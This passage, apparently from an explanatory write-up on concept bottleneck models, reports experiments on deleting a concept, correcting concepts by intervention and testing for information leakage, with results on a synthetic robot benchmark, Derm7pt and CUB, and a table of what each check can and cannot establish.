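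The experiment closest to a deletion involved the concept "has knees", which g could not detect better than chance in the small images. The researchers required its weight to be zero or positive. The true weight is negative, so training set it to zero, which has the same effect as deleting the concept and refitting f. Accuracy before interventions rose because f no longer used random predictions about knees. But correcting every concept added only 1 to 2 points to the constrained model's accuracy, compared with about 8 for the original model, so the original was more accurate after corrections.

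The researchers also developed a leakage test that needs no true concept labels. They replaced a model's soft concept predictions with its own yes-or-no answers. This doesn't change which concepts the model considers present, so a fall in accuracy suggests that f was using extra information in the soft values. The table shows the change in accuracy for CBMs, in percentage points, on the robots whose concepts they replaced:

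| Concepts | Model's own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from the rule | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |

For the automated concepts, replacing the scores with even the true values lowered accuracy, and replacing them with the model's own answers lowered it by a similar amount. The replacement method may have caused part of the drop, because it set each score to an unusually high or low value. A drop after using the model's own answers also doesn't always mean the concepts are bad. In a CEM trained on the rule's concepts, those answers lowered accuracy by 16.4 points, but true values raised it by 18.0.

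The same problem appeared on real images. On Derm7pt, correcting every concept raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8% for a CBM trained on clinicians' labels, but lowered it from 69.7% to 68.8% for a label-free CBM. In a single run on 25 CUB species, the same correction lowered a label-free CBM's accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%.

### What each check can establish

| Check | Can establish | Cannot establish |
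|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by class and group, over several seeds | Who gains or loses from the deletion, if the groups are large enough | Why accuracy changed, or what happens in groups nobody recorded |
| Flip counts | How many predictions changed, and which ones to inspect | Whether a repaired prediction now has a good reason behind it |
| Weights of remaining concepts | Which concepts f relies on more than before | Whether a predicted concept still means what its name suggests |
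| Interventions | Whether users can still improve predictions by correcting concepts | How the model behaves when nobody corrects it |
| LEAK | That predicted concepts are more useful than the recorded ones | That there is no leakage, or that any leakage comes from the deleted concept |
| Probe | That the outputs can predict the deleted concept | Whether f uses that information, or whether the concept is gone |
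| Changing the concept in the input | That the deleted concept still affects predictions on the edited images | That it never affects predictions on other images |
| Synthetic benchmark | What causes a failure when the true rule is available | How often that failure occurs in a real dataset |
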